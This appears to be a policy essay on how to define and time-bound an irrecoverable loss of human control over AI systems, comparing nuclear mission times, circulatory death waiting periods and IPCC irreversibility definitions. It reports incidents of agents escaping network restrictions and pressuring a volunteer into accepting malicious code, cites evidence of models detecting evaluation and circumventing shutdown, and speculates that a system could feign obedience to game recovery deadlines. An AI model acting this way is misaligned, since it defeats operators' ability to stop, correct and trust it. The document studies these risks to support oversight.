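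Shutting down an important enough system may cause more disruption than anyone will accept. Operators can stop almost any AI system by cutting the power to a large enough area, so an assessor who ignores disruption will hardly ever find a loss of control. A usable rule is to write down beforehand the greatest disruption that the operators would accept to stop the system, and to count shutdown as available only within that limit. For a hospital's scheduling agent, the limit might be one day of cancelled appointments. However, people revise such limits in a crisis. A government that would never black out a city in an exercise might do so on the third day of a real emergency, and the loss of control would then end because the government had changed its mind, even though the system had not changed. Setting the limit is also a political judgement, and an assessor can avoid finding most losses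 of control by setting it very high.

If the wrong people take control, the loss continues, as it does for the developer of a stolen model. The hosting company is a less obvious case, because it cut off the last copy in the original story but doesn't run the agent. It makes sense to count control as regained if it is held by anyone who acts at the request of the authorised people or has legal power over the system. It also makes sense to list these parties before an incident, because a party that seizes a system will usually claim to be entitled to it. But a fixed list can go out of date. A regulator might take over under emergency powers passed during the incident, or a bankrupt owner might sell the system to a responsible buyer. Under a strict reading of the list, the loss would continue in both cases.

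Finally, operators may claim an ability they have never tested. After the Medicare breach, OpenAI stated that its current monitoring would have detected the agent's activity and alerted staff for urgent review. That may well be true. The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* reported that the new measures enabled the company to alert New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. This is some evidence that OpenAI can detect and report an intrusion, but little evidence that it can stop one under way. Control should count as regained from the first time a stop or correction command works on the system in its present state, with someone outside the response team checking the result.

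Requiring a test has two drawbacks. A test that stops the system does damage if something important depends on it, so operators will put the test off, and R will overstate how long they were without control. Testing only one part of the system, or making a harmless correction, does less damage but proves less. The more serious drawback is that an AI system might pass the test and resist later. The Institute for Security and Technology lists evidence that AI systems can adjust their behaviour when they detect that someone is evaluating them, and that they can get around shutdown mechanisms to finish a task. Unannounced tests, repeated during the hold period, make a false pass less likely but don't rule it out.

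### Losses with no clear beginning

Many writers expect humans to lose control gradually, rather than at a particular moment as assumed so far. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, loss of control is most likely to emerge gradually, as models gain influence over social and economic life and over decisions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, gives the fullest account of this idea. As Chin and colleagues summarise it, incentives could cause the economy, culture and states each to drift away from what humans prefer, until people are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

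A recovery deadline seems useless against such a process, because R is undefined without an onset. Any onset date an assessor picked would be arbitrary, and moving it by a few years would change the verdict at any horizon short enough to be useful in practice. There may not even be a failed command to mark the onset. Suppose a ministry lets AI systems draft its budget, then choose between the drafts, then negotiate with the AI systems of other ministries. Its officials keep the right to overrule the systems throughout, and every off switch works. Over a decade, the officials lose the knowledge they would need to write a budget themselves, but no one ever sees C(t) fall from 1 to 0.

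The best reply is that regular tests can date the onset even if the loss is gradual. Once a year the ministry could pick a part of the budget at random, switch off the systems involved and require its officials to produce that part, or to reverse a decision the systems had made, within a fixed time and to a standard set beforehand. The onset would fall between the last passed test and the first failed one, as in the warehouse case, but the interval would be wider. Periodic testing also fits the recommendation by Kulveit and colleagues to estimate how disempowered people have become.

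Infrequent tests can leave it unclear whether control was recovered before the deadline. If the ministry passes in March 2030, fails in March 2031 and recovers in September 2031, R lies between six and eighteen months. The loss is irrecoverable at a horizon of three months and recoverable at two years, but at one year it could be either. A 72-hour horizon makes sense only with tests every few hours or equivalent continuous monitoring. This does not settle how long the horizon should be, but for gradual losses it can hardly be shorter than the gap between tests.

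This answers the objection for a ministry or a company. Someone still has to choose the pass mark, though, and if officials' performance declines slowly, that person may be tempted to lower it a little each year, until officials can pass by approving what a system has written. Fixing the standard in advance and having outsiders mark the results would help.

The reply is much weaker for a whole society. Nobody can switch off the AI systems in an economy for a week to see whether people can manage without them. Tests of single institutions can't fully replace such a test, because control at one level doesn't guarantee control at another. For example, each ministry might pass its own test by borrowing officials from the others, even though the ministries would fail if they were all tested at once.

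## How nuclear safety, medicine and climate science set time limits

Even when an assessor can date the start and end of a loss of control, the definition still needs a time limit for recovery. Other fields have had to include time limits in similar definitions. Nuclear engineers mostly use a customary figure, doctors rely on observations of how long a heart can be stopped and still restart, and climate scientists compare recovery time with a stated time scale.

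### The 24-hour mission time

A reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down, because its fuel keeps giving off heat. An analyst drawing the event tree for a fault must decide how long the pumps, valves and generators have to keep working before a path counts as a success. Engineers call this period the *mission time*. In principle, it lasts until the plant reaches a *safe, stable state*. Finnish rules, for example, require the reactor to be shut down and no longer under pressure, with the removal of its remaining heat secure.

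In practice the mission time is usually 24 hours. *Prolonged available time and safe states* (Tyrväinen, Karanta and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the literature and surveyed eight organisations, including five nuclear power companies and two regulators. Most used 24 hours for the stage of the assessment that stops at core damage, although one used 20 hours. For the next stage, which follows what escapes from a damaged core, they used between 24 and 48 hours. The analysis of a storage site for spent fuel used 720 hours. Tyrväinen and colleagues found that analysts often take the 24 hours from earlier practice without working out how long the plant needs to become stable.

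The 2011 Fukushima accident showed that a 24-hour limit can miss a meltdown. In one reactor, a steam-driven pump cooled the core for almost three days after the earthquake, then stopped, and the core melted. An event tree with a 24-hour mission time would have counted that sequence as a success. ASAMPSA_E, a European project on reactor risk, later criticised the habit of setting 24 hours without analysis. Tyrväinen and colleagues suggest that 48 or 72 hours could be more realistic when a plant loses power for a long time, or loses access to the sea or river water that carries away its heat.

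In its handbook *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) still assumes 24 hours for every accident sequence and most components, and tells its analysts that exceptions should be rare. The NRC acknowledges that an earthquake or a storm could leave a plant dependent on its safety equipment for much longer, but its analysts stop at 24 hours if the plant has reached a safe, stable state by then. It can be hard to tell whether a plant has reached that state. Tyrväinen and colleagues found almost no numerical criteria for it, and in many analyses success seems to mean only that the core survived the 24 hours.

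A longer mission time raises the estimated risk because equipment has more time to fail, whereas a longer recovery horizon lowers it because operators have more time to succeed. Suppose a pump fails on average once in 10,000 hours of running (an invented figure). The chance that it fails during its mission is about 0.24% if the mission time is 24 hours and about 0.72% if it is 72 hours. An analyst who wanted a low estimate would therefore shorten the mission time but lengthen the recovery horizon. Safeguards that nuclear engineers have developed against setting a mission time too short may not prevent someone from setting a recovery deadline too late.

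### What happens just after the limit

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calls for more than survival to the end of the mission time. According to Tyrväinen and colleagues' summary of its guidance, *Attributes of Full Scope Level 1 Probabilistic Safety Assessment (PSA) for Applications* (2016), analysts must also have no reason to expect the plant to lose its safety functions soon afterwards. They need compelling evidence that the equipment can run indefinitely, or that there is another way to do the same job and high confidence that operators can put it in place. A plant whose cooling water would run out at hour 25 would not meet this standard at hour 24.

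If a plant is not yet stable at the time limit, the IAEA recommends that the analyst count the sequence as plant damage, extend the mission time until the plant is stable, or add to the model the further steps operators would take to stabilise it. Only some of the organisations in the survey extend the mission time.

The IAEA's condition serves a similar purpose to the hold period in a definition of irrecoverable loss, but it relies on a forecast rather than on waiting. Suppose the horizon is 72 hours and the hold period is 24. Operators regain control of an agent at hour 70 through an emergency network block that expires at hour 95. Control lasts for the full hold period, so the loss counts as recovered, even though everyone involved knew the block would expire. An assessor who also applied the IAEA's condition would reject this recovery. The drawback is that assessors can disagree about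 a forecast, but not about whether 24 hours have passed.

Extending the limit is the one remedy that assessors of AI systems should not copy. For a reactor, a longer mission time gives equipment more time to fail, so it tends to raise the estimated risk unless the analyst also starts counting repairs. Extending a recovery deadline during an AI incident can only change a loss's classification from irrecoverable to recoverable, so the deadline would be meaningless if assessors could extend it case by case.

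Ma and Buell (2016), two researchers at Idaho National Laboratory, argue for an upper limit on mission times. As Tyrväinen and colleagues report, they advise analysts to look at trends in quantities such as the core temperature when a simulation ends. If the values are steady, the analyst can treat the plant as stable. If they are still changing, the simulation should run longer, to 72 hours where practical. Ma and Buell recommend 72 hours as the maximum because they expect predictions to become less accurate over longer periods, and because somebody is more likely by then to end the accident by means that the model leaves out. They also recommend testing how sensitive such results are to the assumptions.

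One organisation in the survey complained that long mission times made equipment failures almost inevitable in its models, which did not match its operators' experience. This supports setting a maximum. But Ma and Buell's argument is about how far ahead a reactor analysis remains credible. It does not show that accidents are over after 72 hours, or give a reason to use 72 hours for other kinds of system.

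### The wait before doctors declare death

Surgeons may not take a patient's vital organs until doctors have declared the patient dead. Some donors are patients in intensive care whose families have agreed to withdraw life support. After circulation stops, doctors wait to see whether the heart restarts by itself, which they call *autoresuscitation*. If it does not, and nobody is going to restart it, they declare death. Most protocols recommend waiting 5 minutes, according to *Resumption of Cardiac Activity after Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Measures* (Dhanani, Hornby and colleagues, 2021), but practices vary from 2 to 10 minutes. In some cases surgeons took organs from infants after 75 seconds without a pulse, which led to a debate about the shortest acceptable wait.

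Dhanani and colleagues wanted to know how long a heart can pause before it restarts. They followed 631 adults who died after doctors withdrew life support in 20 intensive care units in Canada, the Czech Republic and the Netherlands. A catheter in an artery measured each patient's blood pressure and electrodes recorded the heart's electrical activity, in most cases for 30 minutes after the declaration of death. The researchers counted a restart if at least one heartbeat produced a pulse of 5 millimetres of mercury or more, after at least 60 seconds without such a pulse. (A healthy pulse is around 40.)

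The researchers had complete recordings for 480 patients. In 67 of them, or 14%, the heart restarted at least once, but bedside staff had correctly reported only five of these cases. The longest pause before a restart was 4 minutes 20 seconds. The renewed heart activity was usually brief, with a median of 3.9 seconds, but in one case it continued for more than 13 minutes. Some patients had more than one restart, so there were 77 in all. The lengths of the pauses before these restarts show how many each waiting period would have missed.

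| Waiting period | Restarts after a longer pause |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 22 of 77 |
| 3 minutes | 8 of 77 |
| 4 minutes | 1 of 77 |
| 5 minutes | 0 of 77 |

The usual 5-minute wait is therefore 40 seconds longer than the longest pause in the study. Unlike the 24-hour mission time, it is supported by direct evidence, and a doctor who proposed a 2-minute wait would have to account for the 22 restarts that came after longer pauses.

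Seeing no restart after 5 minutes does not prove that one could never happen. The recordings covered the full 30 minutes for 432 patients. If the true chance of a restart after 5 minutes were q, the probability of seeing none in these patients would be (1 − q)⁴³², which is 2.5% when q is about 0.85%, so Dhanani and colleagues put the chance at less than 1%. By the same calculation, an assessor who had followed just ten losses of control far beyond the horizon and seen no late recovery could rule out only a chance of late recovery above about 31%.

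The 5-minute limit also depends on the kind of patient. Dhanani and colleagues excluded patients for whom doctors planned to attempt resuscitation. After doctors have tried resuscitation and stopped, the longest reported pause before a heart restarted by itself is 10 minutes. A waiting period long enough for one group can be too short for another. Losses of control may differ at least as much, for instance between an agent on a company's own servers and one with copies on several continents.

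Dhanani and colleagues counted a single heartbeat as a restart, so they required no hold period. This was the cautious choice because doctors want above all to avoid declaring someone dead too early. The same rule would be lax for an assessor who is more worried about overlooking a loss of control, because even a momentary return of control would count as recovery.

### Permanent and irreversible

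Most death statutes require an irreversible loss of circulation and breathing. Even a perfectly chosen waiting period would not show that a heart could never beat again, because surgeons have taken hearts from infants declared dead and restarted them in other infants.

The neurologist James Bernat has tried to resolve this conflict in *How the distinction between "irreversible" and "permanent" illuminates circulatory-respiratory death determination* (2010), which calls a loss of function *permanent* if it will not reverse and *irreversible* if it cannot. Circulation has stopped permanently when the heart will not restart by itself and nobody will restart it. For organ donors, the waiting period deals with the possibility that the heart restarts by itself, and an order not to resuscitate deals with the possibility that someone restarts it. Without circulation, the body always deteriorates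 quickly until the loss is irreversible. Bernat therefore regards permanence as a "perfect surrogate indicator" of irreversibility that lets doctors declare death sooner.

Opponents reply that this replaces a diagnosis with a prognosis. They argue that knowing a loss will soon become irreversible only means knowing that the patient is going to die, and a patient who is going to die is still alive. *Donation after cardiocirculatory death*, a paper calling for a moratorium on such donations, argues that death is a state of the body, so two bodies in exactly the same state must be either both dead or both alive. But if two patients had both been without a pulse for five minutes and only one had an order against resuscitation, Bernat's account would allow doctors to declare that patient dead while they were still trying to save the other.

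Bernat concedes part of this in *The Debate over Death Determination in DCD* (donation after circulatory determination of death), a reply to the philosopher Don Marquis. Bernat accepts that, conceptually, these patients are not unequivocally dead until the loss is irreversible, but defends declaring them dead sooner on the basis of medical practice. Doctors declare death in the same way for other patients who have orders against resuscitation, and the US model law on death requires them to follow accepted medical standards.

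The objection seems right about what the word means. It is weaker against the practice as long as the forecast is almost never wrong, and the recordings from Dhanani and colleagues suggest that it almost never is after five minutes. More recordings can't settle the ethical question of whether a nearly certain forecast is good enough for taking someone's organs.

For a time-bounded definition of lost control, the debate separates three claims that the word *irrecoverable* can blur: that control *has not* returned within the horizon, that it *will not* return, and that it *cannot*. If R is greater than T, only the first is established. Doctors can move from the first claim to the second because they have data on late restarts and an order not to intervene. After a loss of control over an AI system, such data hardly exist, and people normally keep trying to intervene.

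They might also give up. For example, a government might decide never to order a long power cut across a whole region, even though nothing else would stop an agent. If the agent is never stopped, the loss is permanent in Bernat's sense but not irreversible, because a different government could still order the power cut. An assessor who reported the loss as irreversible would be presenting a political decision as a technical fact.

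### Irreversible on a stated time scale

Some changes to the climate take thousands of years to undo, so scientists can't observe a full recovery. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for the United Nations, therefore defines irreversibility by comparing two lengths of time. It has compared different ones in different reports.

The IPCC's *Annex III Glossary* (2013), part of its Fifth Assessment Report (AR5), defines a changed state as irreversible on a given time scale if natural recovery takes significantly longer than the system took to reach that state. *Annex VII* (2021), part of the Sixth Assessment Report (AR6), instead requires that recovery take substantially longer than the time scale of interest. The same change can therefore be irreversible under one definition but not the other.

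| Time to reach the changed state | Time to recover naturally | Irreversible under AR5? | Irreversible under AR6, if the time scale of interest is 100 years? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 60 years | Yes | No |
| 1,000 years | 1,200 years | No | Yes |

(The table assumes that recovery has to take at least twice as long to count as "significantly" or "substantially" longer. The IPCC gives no figure for either word.)

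A definition of lost control modelled on AR5 would compare how long recovery takes with how long it took to lose control. This has some appeal, because nobody would have to choose a number of hours and the limit would adjust to fast and slow losses. But software can act in seconds, so almost any loss that took people an afternoon to end would count as irreversible. If a ministry lost control of its budget over ten years and needed another ten to regain it, the loss would count as reversible. The assessor would also have to decide when the slow loss began.

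The AR6 test is close to the condition R > T, with the time scale of interest as the horizon T. The main difference is that AR6 requires recovery to take "substantially" longer than that time scale. If the time scale is 72 hours, two assessors could disagree about whether an 80-hour recovery meets the AR6 test, but it meets R > T. The AR6 wording, however, avoids treating recoveries of 71 and 73 hours as very different.

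Both IPCC definitions consider only recovery through natural processes, so a future technology that removed carbon dioxide from the air would not make a change reversible. With AI systems, by contrast, control returns in most cases because people act to restore it, although an agent might stop on its own when it runs out of money to rent servers.

The climate definitions also do not specify how complete a recovery must be. According to the IPCC, between 15% and 40% of a pulse of carbon dioxide remains in the atmosphere for more than 1,000 years. Whether the atmosphere has recovered by then depends on how much remaining carbon dioxide a definition allows. A definition of lost control avoids this problem if it counts control as recovered only when it covers every running copy of the AI system.

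Climate scientists have a habit of stating the time scale next to the word "irreversible", and other fields could easily do the same. The AR6 glossary describes one kind of ice-sheet retreat as irreversible "on the decadal to centennial time scale". This guards against the common misunderstanding that "irreversible" means forever. After news organisations reported on a leaked draft that warned of irreversible impacts, The World's *The climate word of the day is 'irreversible'* had to explain that it does not. An assessor who writes "irrecoverable at 72 hours" every time makes the same misreading less likely.

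### When the system can adapt

Ma and Buell's advice to look at the trend at the end of the period is useful for AI systems too. Two agents may both be beyond control at hour 72, but one may have shrunk from 40 running copies to 3, while the other has grown from 40 to 4,000. Both losses count as irrecoverable at 72 hours, and only the trend shows which is likely to end soon. The trend may matter more for an AI system than for a reactor, because a reactor becomes easier to cool as its fuel gives off less heat after shutdown, whereas an AI system becomes harder to stop as it gains copies, money and access.

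A time limit based on past recoveries is less reliable for AI than for medicine or nuclear safety because an AI system might adapt to the people working on it, unlike a stopped heart or an overheated reactor. The patients in Dhanani and colleagues' study are a good guide to the next patient because human hearts work in much the same way from year to year. AI developers replace their models within months, and a new model's training data may include published accounts of how responders stopped an earlier one. Even if every recovery so far took less than 50 hours, the next could take 500.

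People also learn from incidents. A hosting company that took three days to close accounts might arrange to do it within an hour next time, and older records would then overstate the recovery time. Past cases can mislead in either direction, so an assessor needs to know which system and which responders the figures came from.

An adaptive system could also respond to the deadline itself. Publishing a 5-minute waiting period doesn't affect when hearts restart. But if a regulator announced that emergency powers would apply after 72 hours without control, a system that knew the rule might start obeying commands at hour 71 and resist again once the hold period was over. This is speculative, and the system would have to plan over several days and understand how responders make decisions. A regulator could make such timing harder by varying the hold period and keeping its length secret until the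 incident was over. But outsiders could then check the verdict only afterwards, and the operators would not know how long they had to keep control for the recovery to count.

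## Choosing the horizon for an AI system

Assessors of AI lack the hundreds of recorded cases that doctors have, and they have no industry custom like the 24-hour mission time. They can still argue for a horizon on one of three grounds. It could match the time until nobody can prevent serious harm, the time that a competent response needs, or the point after which further waiting rarely brings control back. These grounds can lead to very different numbers for the same system.

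### The time until harm

Nuclear risk analysts use *human reliability analysis* to estimate how often people fail at a task, such as opening a valve by hand. To work out whether operators can act soon enough, they use a standard timeline, which Tyrväinen and colleagues reproduce from US guidance:

- The *system time window* runs from the start of the event until the action no longer helps, typically because irreversible damage has occurred.
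- The *delay* runs from the start of the event until an operator acknowledges the alarm or other cue.
- The *time available* is the window minus the delay.
- The *time required* is the time to diagnose the problem and decide what to do, plus the time to do it.
- The *time margin* is the time available minus the time required, as a percentage of the time required.

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to prepare its payments. At 8 p.m. the agent stops obeying commands and starts adding payments to strangers. The bank sends the night's payments at 6 a.m. and can't recall them, so the window is 10 hours. Nobody looks at the alerts until midnight, a delay of 4 hours, which leaves 6 hours available. The staff need 1 hour to understand the problem and 3 hours to lock the agent out, so the time required is 4 hours. The margin is (6 − 4) / 4, or 50%. The staff regain control at 4 a.m., 2 hours before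 the payments leave.

A margin of 50% means that the staff could take 50% longer and still finish in time. If they had noticed two hours later, the margin would have been zero. In SPAR-H, a method for estimating human error, an action at a shut-down reactor is ten times as likely to fail as normal if operators have only just enough time, and a tenth as likely if they have at least five times as long as they need, a margin of at least 400%.

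If the horizon depends on harm, it should equal the system time window, which is 10 hours here. The money could then have gone in every loss counted as irrecoverable, so the count is useful to people who care about payments rather than recovery times. The window also doesn't depend on how good the response team is, so a company can't get a longer horizon by responding slowly.

The window depends on when the agent stops obeying and on which harm is being considered. If the same agent stopped obeying at 5 a.m., the company would have one hour instead of ten. The agent might also be copying customer records while it adds payments, and that harm would have a different window. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) cites a review of more than 750 serious cyber incidents in which the fastest intrusions took a median of 72 minutes from break-in to data theft, about four times faster than a year earlier. People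 directed these attacks, but an agent beyond control could presumably copy files as quickly. An assessor therefore has to name the harm before setting the horizon, which may not be possible for an agent that nobody can reach but that does nothing.

### The time a competent response needs

For the payments agent, a horizon that depends on the response would be 8 hours, which is the 4-hour delay plus the 4 hours of work. The delay counts because the recovery time R is measured from the onset. An assessor who used only the 4 hours of work would set a horizon that expires at midnight, just as the staff begin.

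Companies can measure response times in drills, but they can rarely measure the time until harm. A loss that lasts longer than a competent response would take also deserves investigation, since either the response was poor or the system was unusually hard to control. However, a horizon based on response time ignores harm that occurs before control is regained. If the staff needed 7 hours of work instead of 4, they would regain control at 7 a.m., and an 11-hour horizon would classify the loss as recoverable even though the payments had left an hour earlier. Slow companies would also get longer horizons, unless someone outside the company decided what counts as a competent response.

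How long a response takes depends on its goal. According to slides by In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that works with US government agencies, it can take weeks to understand why an AI system went wrong. In-Q-Tel therefore wants every system to have a short-term containment plan before anyone deploys it. The time needed to stop the system is usually the relevant one for choosing a horizon, because the ability to shut it down is enough for control.

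People make fewer mistakes with more time, so it may seem that they should have as long as possible. Tyrväinen and colleagues report how often staff at Savannah River, a US nuclear site, would fail to diagnose an accident and identify the right recovery action.

| Time for recovery | Recommended probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Less than 24 hours | 10% |
| 24 to 48 hours | 0.3% |
| 3 to 7 days | 0.003% |

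By these figures, a second day makes failure about 33 times less likely. But the figures come from a model rather than from records of long recoveries, and the two lower ones are for simple actions. The 0.3% also assumes that staff follow checklists and that a fresh shift may catch the previous shift's errors. At Fukushima, operators opened the containment vents hours late. They had to wait for people to leave a nearby town, equipment failed, and conditions at the plant got worse while they waited. They also worked long shifts with little food or rest. An AI agent could also use a second day to make more copies of itself or open more accounts.

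The average recovery time would be a poor horizon for an AI system, although some nuclear risk assessments set the mission time of emergency generators to the average time the power grid takes to come back. If control is equally likely to return in each hour that it remains lost, about 37% of losses last longer than the average, so many ordinary losses would count as irrecoverable.

### The point where waiting rarely helps

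The remaining ground for choosing a horizon is that losses of control lasting that long rarely end later. This ground is closest to the ordinary meaning of *irrecoverable*, and to the doctors' five-minute wait. Suppose, with invented figures, that an industry has recorded 200 losses of control, of which 60 are still going on after one day and 20 after a week. Only one of those 20 ends in the following month. A one-day horizon would be too early, because two-thirds of the losses still open at that point end within the week. With a one-week horizon, losses classed as irrecoverable would rarely need to be reclassified.

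Nobody has 200 such records for AI. Even with them, choosing the horizon this way would ignore harm as much as choosing it by response time does, since a loss of control that ended on the sixth day might have been a disaster by the second.

The records could also be misleading if responders know the horizon. If the horizon is a week, they might send most of the team home after that because the loss now counts as irrecoverable. Few late recoveries would then follow, and the data would seem to confirm that a week was the right limit. Doctors don't have this problem with organ donors, because nobody tries to restart the heart before or after the limit.

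Until such records exist, the best approach is to set the horizon no shorter than the response time and no longer than the time until harm. For the payments agent, that means 8 to 10 hours. With a shorter horizon, even a competent response would come too late to count, and with a longer one, some losses would count as recovered although the money had gone. If the response time exceeds the time until harm, no horizon satisfies both limits. The assessor should then use the time until harm and accept that nearly every loss will count as irrecoverable, because a longer horizon would hide the company's need for a faster response.

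### Response times in studies and incidents

Research on AI emergencies includes few numbers for these limits. Somani and colleagues recommend "rapid and flexible" containment measures but do not define "rapid" in hours in their summary. The Institute for Security and Technology proposes warning levels from 0 to 5, based on evidence of dangerous behaviour and the harm done, not on duration.

Gruetzemacher also grades responses by severity, but the framework helps with timing in two ways. For accidental losses, such as a feedback loop between trading agents, it recommends automatic circuit breakers, which could act within seconds. Against a system that works against its operators, it recommends escalating steps and keeping each in place until checks confirm that the threat has gone, which could take any length of time. It also separates containing a system from neutralising it. A contained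 system may still be running, for example on a network that responders have cut off. Under the definition used here, responders regain control only when they can stop or correct the system, so R can be much longer than the time to containment.

In the worst cases, copies of the system have spread around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three ways the United States could respond on its own: damaging electronics with nuclear explosions in space, shutting down the internet, and releasing other AI tools to hunt the system or deprive it of computing power. Vermeer expects none of them to be reliable. They are meant to work on a "short timescale", which the paper does not define. Covering the area of the mainland United States with strong electromagnetic pulses would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, with a gap of unknown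 length between them.

Vermeer's clearest figure concerns the domain name system, which translates names such as those in web addresses into the numbers that computers use. If its root servers went down, most lookups would fail only after about a day, because other servers keep temporary copies of the information. A day is therefore how long this one measure would need to take effect. It is not an estimate of when anyone would regain control, because an AI system could use the numbers directly.

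Exercises suggest that people may need longer than 72 hours just to understand the problem. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran a scenario four times at RAND, a US research organisation, with participants playing the president's senior security advisers. They faced a huge cyberattack and learned about a week later, in game time, that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then because the agents had spread so far. The designers chose the one-week delay, so it is not a measurement of how long identifying the cause would take. If it did take a week, a 72-hour horizon would expire before the government knew it was dealing with an AI system.

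Real incidents have been much smaller, and they provide better evidence on timing. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got round its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service while trying to identify the author of a blog post. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report, the monitoring system raised an alert after about 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the run continued for about two and a half hours, and OpenAI afterwards revised its procedures for intervening.

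The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar experience while testing the hacking abilities of AI models. It found 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code, but the volunteer refused. AISI's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), dates the activity to 25 to 28 July. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of noticing unusual traffic leaving its systems, according to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*.

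| Incident in 2026 | Time until a person looked into it | Time from then until it was over |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI training run, September | About 18 minutes | A little over 2 hours |
| AISI tests, July | Probably days | About 1 hour |
| Medicare breach, June | Up to 54 days | Unknown, as the run had probably ended |

These are response times and not necessarily recovery times, because no report mentions a stop command that failed. In September, OpenAI's staff may have been able to stop the run all along. But the figures suggest that developers can end a run on their own machines within an hour or two of looking into it, and that the delay before they look can range from minutes to weeks. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports two further cases that OpenAI rated as critical but did not discover or disclose until months later. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Discovers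 More AI Agent Containment Breaches During Hacking Probe* reports that the Hugging Face attack began with an agent that went rogue inside OpenAI's own network for days. In the same article, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, said of OpenAI and Anthropic, "It seems like they weren't even looking."

A horizon that starts at the onset of loss of control will therefore often test a company's monitoring more than its ability to stop the system, which is a reason to report the detection delay separately.

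### Ranges for three settings

The horizons below are illustrations, not established standards, and the evidence behind them is thin.

| Setting | Illustrative horizon |
|---|---|
| An agent inside one company's systems | 4 to 24 hours |
| A model running on machines outside its developer's reach | 3 to 14 days |
| AI on which essential services depend, sudden loss | 4 hours to 3 days |
| AI on which essential services depend, gradual loss | 1 to 2 years |

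When an agent runs inside one company's systems, the company can revoke its passwords or, if necessary, switch off the machines. The incidents at OpenAI and AISI suggest that this takes an hour or two once somebody is looking. Four hours is therefore a reasonable horizon for a company that monitors its agents continuously, and 24 hours allows for a night when nobody is on duty. If the agent can reach records worth stealing, the 72-minute figure for data theft supports a horizon of about an hour, even though nearly every loss of control would then count as irrecoverable.

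US lawmakers have proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require AI companies to create a single access point for shutting down their AI (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI bot's rogue attack rattles industry leaders, policymakers and consumers*, 2026). Such a switch would justify a shorter horizon because staff could stop an agent faster, though they would still need as long to notice a problem and decide what to do. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) covers both the agent's long run and the push for kill switches, but Mediafax's timings suggest that OpenAI lost most of the time after the alarm.

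A developer whose model runs on other people's machines needs help from hosting companies, the police and perhaps foreign governments. A three-day horizon allows two days for people to agree on a measure like Vermeer's and one for it to take effect. A two-week horizon allows a week to identify the cause, as in the RAND scenario, and another to act. A horizon closer to three days is safer if the system can copy itself. Gruetzemacher describes a "self-exfiltration window", a short period when such a system is independent but still relies on machines that responders can identify. The horizon should ideally expire before this window closes, but nobody knows how long the window lasts.

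No horizon helps if the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download. The developer can't recall every copy, so R is infinite from the first day. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes exercises with officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France that introduced a model of this kind halfway through, and the governments lost their leverage over the original developer. For published models, an assessor should apply the definition to a particular running agent and its operator, not to the model as a whole.

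For essential services, the horizon should depend on how long the service can manage without the AI system. Suppose the agent scheduling a hospital's operations stops obeying and nobody can shut it down. If the staff can ignore it and plan on paper for 12 hours before having to cancel operations, the horizon should be at most 12 hours. Backup arrangements vary widely. Tyrväinen and colleagues report that an emergency diesel generator at a nuclear plant typically has enough fuel for 4 to 6 hours in its nearest tank and for several days in larger tanks outside. The range of 4 hours to 3 days reflects this variation. Much longer horizons would be hard to defend because, according to Gruetzemacher, even a few days of disruption to digital infrastructure could cause severe shortages of goods.

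These services also face gradual loss of control, which Gruetzemacher calls "slow capture" and expects to take years. If officials test themselves once a year, as in the ministry example, a horizon of one to two years would give them at least one more test after a failure.

### Who gains from a long horizon

A longer horizon can never increase the number of irrecoverable losses, so a developer will want a long one if its licence, insurance premium or reputation depends on that number. For example, a company whose drills usually end after 30 hours has a reason to propose 48 hours instead of 24. An insurer that pays out only for irrecoverable losses also gains from a long horizon, while a group that campaigns for stricter rules gains from a short one.

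Fixing the horizon in advance prevents anyone from moving it after an incident, when a few extra hours could change whether the loss of control counts as irrecoverable. But a company that has run drills already knows roughly how long it takes to recover, so it can choose a horizon it expects to meet easily. A fixed horizon that suits one year's systems may also not suit the next year's.

An independent body could choose the horizon instead. It would still need to know how quickly a system can cause harm and how quickly staff can stop it, and the developer holds most of this information. In the exercises by Shamir and colleagues, governments had no trustworthy way to assess the model, so they had to rely on the developer's possibly biased assessment. The state had also publicly funded the developer, so acting against it meant admitting a failure. The body should therefore be independent of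 any ministry that has invested in the developer and able to run its own drills.

Reporting several horizons, such as one day, three days, a week and a month, makes it much harder to hide an unfavourable result. Readers can see, for example, that a company had six irrecoverable losses at one day but none at a week, though the company will probably publicise the second figure. A legal duty also needs a single trigger, so someone still has to choose one horizon. The EU's code offers no more guidance on this choice than the American laws do, because its deadlines are also for reporting. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) describes these deadlines as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

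Developers would help most by also publishing the recovery time of every loss, together with the hold period, so that anyone could apply a different horizon. This would not help with losses that a company never discovers or whose onset it dates too late.

### Whether hours are the right unit

A faster system can do more damage within a 72-hour horizon than a slower one. According to the Paris Peace Forum, one measure of what AI systems can do without intervention was doubling every 4.7 months in early 2026, compared with an earlier estimate of eight months. At the faster rate, the measure grows almost sixfold in a year. If the amount of work systems could do per hour grew as quickly, a system could do in about 12 hours what one from a year earlier did in 72. This comparison is rough, because systems may become able to do harder things without doing them faster.

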